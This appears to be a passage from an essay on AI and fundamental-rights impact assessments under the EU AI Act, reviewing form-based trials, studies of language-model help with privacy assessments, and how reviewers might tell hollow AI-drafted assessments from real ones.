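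A form can't meet all of those needs. For *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people who design or develop AI products, after each had tried a structured privacy assessment. One said the biggest hurdle was starting from a blank page, and a form removes that hurdle. Another expected a boss to say that privacy was "not our first priority". A third thought developers' reports would never reach the company's leadership, because developers wouldn't want to get in trouble for having missed a risk. A better form could make this last problem worse, because developers would find more risks and so have more to hide.

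There is no shortage of forms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of templates for "responsible AI" (RAI), and its title recalls the construction workers who thought that Take 5 cards were for somebody else. Researchers have tested several templates with users, but mostly in ways that reveal more about the document than about what a deployer would do with it:

- For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared a completed report with a baseline version in 30-minute interviews. This tests how well a report reads, not how hard it is to write.
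- For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), research interns at a technology company had a week to complete a template about their own project. Of the 17 who signed up, 15 finished, but they were volunteers.
- *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, found preliminary evidence that existing templates can change which problems people consider urgent. It also found the templates incomplete, and many don't specify who should fill them in.

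### Trials of rights assessments

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry. It is a 99-page questionnaire on why an organization wants an algorithm, what data go into it, how staff will use it, and whether its purpose justifies the effects on people's rights. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report by Russo Botero and Scott for a Spanish consumer federation, describes a pilot in which teams used FRAIA on 15 Dutch government algorithms already in operation.

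Each assessment took five hours of meetings, not counting preparation, surveys and citizen panels. If six people attended, which is a guess, the meetings took 30 person-hours, about a third of the usual estimate for a hospital FMEA. Most teams identified some harm and planned improvements, such as better technical validation or staff training. One assessment led to the end of a fraud-detection algorithm, a clearer effect than any on record in the American cases.

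The pilot had favorable conditions, though. Every team volunteered, and a facilitator led the discussion. Some participants found the questions ambiguous and often needed the facilitator or colleagues to clarify them. The developers consider an independent facilitator essential and have suggested that the government create a pool of trained facilitators. An organization that only has to submit a form may well skip the facilitator, and nobody has shown that the questionnaire works as well when one person fills it in alone.

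The Catalan data protection authority has published an assessment model specifically for the AI Act. Its guide gives an estimate of two or three three-hour meetings, if the right people attend. The team describes the system, fills in matrices for the likelihood and severity of each risk, and then plans and monitors safeguards. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) reports that Alessandro Mantelero, the legal scholar who led the working group, has criticized the Dutch questionnaire for failing to assess the affected rights adequately. His approach puts more weight on rating the risk to each right. Ratings force a team to take a position, but two sincere groups can differ widely on them, as the London hospital teams did.

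Two newer proposals add work. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and includes a questionnaire. It has five phases: planning; assessing and reducing the harms; deciding whether to deploy and reporting publicly; monitoring; and consulting affected groups throughout. An organization that follows the guide does considerably more than Article 27 requires.

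In *Proposing PaFRIA*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues also build participation into the process. They refined their version with deployers, people affected by AI systems, and experts, and turned the six groups of tensions that came up into design principles. Designing a form with the people it affects should make its questions more relevant. Testing whether such a form also leads to better decisions would require comparing it with a simpler one on the same systems.

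### One question asked three ways

Suppose a city plans to use AI to rank benefit claims, so that investigators can check the most suspicious ones for fraud. The assessment has to cover unfair treatment of claimants. The table shows three ways to ask about this, with invented answers and illustrative estimates of the effort each takes.

| Type of question | The city's answer | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
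| Have you considered whether the system could treat some groups unfairly? (yes/no) | Yes | 1 minute |
| How likely and how severe is unfair treatment? (1–5 each) | 2 × 4 = 8, medium risk | 30 minutes |
| Which honest claimants will the system flag most often, how do you know, and what will you change? | People who moved recently, according to a test on past claims. We will remove address changes from the model, test it again, and keep paying claimants during checks. | 12 hours |

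The "yes" is true even if one person thought about the problem for only a minute. The score looks more rigorous, but a colleague who rated the likelihood 4 instead of 2 would have gotten 16, and a reader couldn't tell which score was right.

The city needs data to answer the third question. Suppose it runs the system on 1,000 old claims that investigators have already checked, 200 of them from people who had moved in the past year. The system flags 40 of these 200 claims, but 36 of the 40 are honest. It flags 60 of the other 800, and 42 of those are honest. The system has therefore wrongly flagged 18% of the claims from people who had moved, but only about 5% of the rest. Someone else can repeat this test, and the result suggests a change the city can make.

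Asking for reasons doesn't guarantee good ones. The city could write, "The system does not use ethnicity, so it treats all claimants equally." A reader who knows the benefits system would probably object that frequent moves can be a proxy for recent migration. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, an online training module, gives similar examples of what migrant organizations could contribute, such as how informal housing or mismatched documents can lead a system to flag honest people.

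The extra effort also limits how often a form can require such answers. At the rates in the table, 20 yes/no questions would take 20 minutes, 20 scores would take 10 hours, and 20 reasoned answers would take 240 hours. A form with three questions that require evidence and 17 yes/no questions would take a little over 36 hours. That fits with the EDPS survey, in which forms that required specific reasons did best, but whoever writes the form has to choose the three questions well.

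### People working with AI suggestions

A language model could write any of the answers in the table within seconds. An AI agent with access to the old claims could also run the test, which would save much of the 12 hours. *Article 27* of the AI Act instructs the AI Office to develop the FRIA questionnaire "including through an automated tool". *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes one that could infer some of the effects on people's rights from information the deployer has already entered.

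Lee and colleagues ran the best test of AI help with privacy assessments. They randomly assigned 24 practitioners, none of them privacy experts, to complete an assessment either with a structured form alone or with a tool that followed the same steps and offered suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. The product was an invented meeting assistant or social media feature. Each participant had 25 minutes to describe three privacy risks and 15 minutes to plan how to reduce them. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing which had been written with the tool.

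| Experts' average rating (1–6) | Form only | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan deals with the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan fits this product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

Both groups had the same time, so the study doesn't measure how much time the suggestions save. It does show that the suggestions can help people without privacy training produce assessments that experts rate about a point higher. People who had only the form named relevant risks, but ratings of their plans for dealing with those risks averaged closer to "slightly disagree" than to "slightly agree".

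Participants rated the two versions about equally easy to use (both 76 out of 100) and equally useful. Designers who relied on users' opinions would therefore have missed the difference in quality.

Some participants accepted the model's suggestions unchanged, and others edited them or used them to think of new risks. Lee and colleagues don't report how often each happened. One participant dismissed a suggestion to "obtain consent" as too obvious to deserve credit. Another warned that less experienced people might think "sure, this looks good" and accept any suggestion. The participants were explaining their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone with a deadline.

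Teams use AI suggestions more sparingly. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people assessed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams could use an AI tool. For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 96 risks and 78 countermeasures, compared with 80 and 54 for the teams without it, and raters judged the AI-assisted teams' ideas more plausible. For the kidney system, the teams with AI listed only slightly more risks (46 compared with 42) but twice as many countermeasures (59 compared with 29), and the quality ratings hardly differed.

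The chatbot comparison had three teams on each side and the kidney system comparison had two, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of the difference. The raters, whom the researchers recruited online, had legal or AI engineering jobs and may not have recognized a good point about transplants.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Participants mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and one said that under time pressure the team became less critical of what it suggested. They were happiest to let it sort their notes into groups. People tended to raise the broader, longer-term risks, while the AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

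In the chatbot workshops, the teams with AI listed more risks, yet they ended up less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it. They may have been right to feel reassured, because they had also thought of more countermeasures, but nobody had put any of them in place.

### What models miss on their own

In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested how language models analyze privacy risks without human help. They collected 499 privacy impact assessments from US federal agencies and chose the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the system description from the risk analysis. They gave five models the descriptions and asked for up to ten risks and ten countermeasures, then used another model to compare the answers with what the agencies had written.

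GPT-5.4-mini, the best performer overall, found 42% of the risks the agencies had recorded, and 44% of the risks it listed matched one of theirs. Part of this modest overlap is generic. About 19% of the risks matched even when Zheng and colleagues compared each agency's list with the list for a randomly chosen other system.

On average, the models missed about 31% of the risks involving security breaches and unauthorized access, but 91% of those involving people being unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency holds on them. In the benefits example, a model with this weakness would list hacking as a risk but omit the risk that a claimant can't contest a false flag. EU institutions made much the same mistake in their DPIAs, so an official who checks a model's draft may not notice what is missing.

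These results understate what AI can do now, because Zheng and colleagues tested only small models. Stronger models would probably find more, and even a small one might do better if told specifically to consider appeals. Some of the models' suggestions that didn't match the agency's may also have been good, because agencies can overlook risks, as the State Department did with its passport chips.

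A model can do one part of an assessment well and another part less well. In an older experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe harms from five uses of AI, including hiring and loan decisions. When the model's scenario made sense, the harms were meaningful in about 94% of cases, but the rights it named were meaningful in only 58%. GPT-3.5 also rated nearly every harm as both severe and likely, so the ratings didn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Current models are much better, but a deployer can still check whether a draft treats every risk as equally urgent.

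Claims that AI drafting tools save effort in hazard analysis are stronger than the published measurements. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language models on STPA analyses that engineers had built for real systems, and report high accuracy and less work for the engineers. But reproducing parts of a finished analysis is easier than starting one, because someone has already decided which people and machines to include.

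*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the drafting tools. It identifies hazards including an unlogged request to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed while the software's own checks still show errors. The last resembles the handover of the unfinished Nimrod safety case.

### Cheaper judgment or cheaper pretense?

The case for AI drafting is that experts are scarce and spend much of their time on work that doesn't need them. The gains Lee and colleagues measured support this, as does the workshop teams' preference for help with sorting and note-taking. A privacy officer who starts from a decent draft could spend the time saved asking caseworkers what happens to people who are wrongly flagged.

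But an organization can also submit the AI draft and skip the afternoon. Hollow forms already took little time, so making them faster changes the incentives only a little. The greater danger is that reviewers will find them harder to recognize. In the earlier model, suppose AI cuts a real assessment from 40 hours of work to 30 and a hollow one from two hours to a few minutes. If reviewers still catch 15% of hollow forms, the real assessment remains the better choice, with a burden of 20 hours against 30 for the hollow form. If fluent drafts reduce that rate to 5%, the hollow form's burden falls to 10 hours and it becomes the better choice, even though real assessments have become easier.

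There is some reason to expect such a drop. The Dutch developers told Russo Botero and Scott that experienced readers can tell when someone has filled in the questionnaire with minimal effort. They presumably rely on signs such as short, vague answers, which a language model removes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, experts rated forty minutes of work about a point higher when the author had AI help, so the quality of the text was a poorer guide to effort. But none of these experiments tested whether reviewers could tell a hollow AI draft from an assessment that somebody had really carried out, so the size of the drop is a guess.

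ECNL's training module lists signs of a strong FRIA, including a detailed description of the system, specific safeguards, alternatives such as not using AI, and a plan for monitoring. A model can now produce all of these from almost no information about the city using the system. The list is still useful for finding what a draft lacks, but a reviewer needs evidence from outside the document to tell whether the assessment work was done.

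| Claim in the city's draft | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The system flags few honest claimants | Run it on a random sample of old claims |
| A caseworker reviews every flag | Read the last 50 reviews and count how many flags caseworkers overruled |
| The city consulted migrant organizations | Phone one and ask what it objected to and what changed |
| The city considered not using AI | Compare the date of the assessment with the date of the purchase contract |

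Checks like these take hours instead of minutes, but a reviewer could do one or two per assessment, chosen at random. A log of what the model wrote and what staff changed would help less, because people can edit a draft without thinking and can accept a good suggestion after careful thought. Asking the official who signed the assessment to explain its main risk without looking at the document may reveal more. An official who had worked through the city's old claims could say right away why people who have just moved get flagged.
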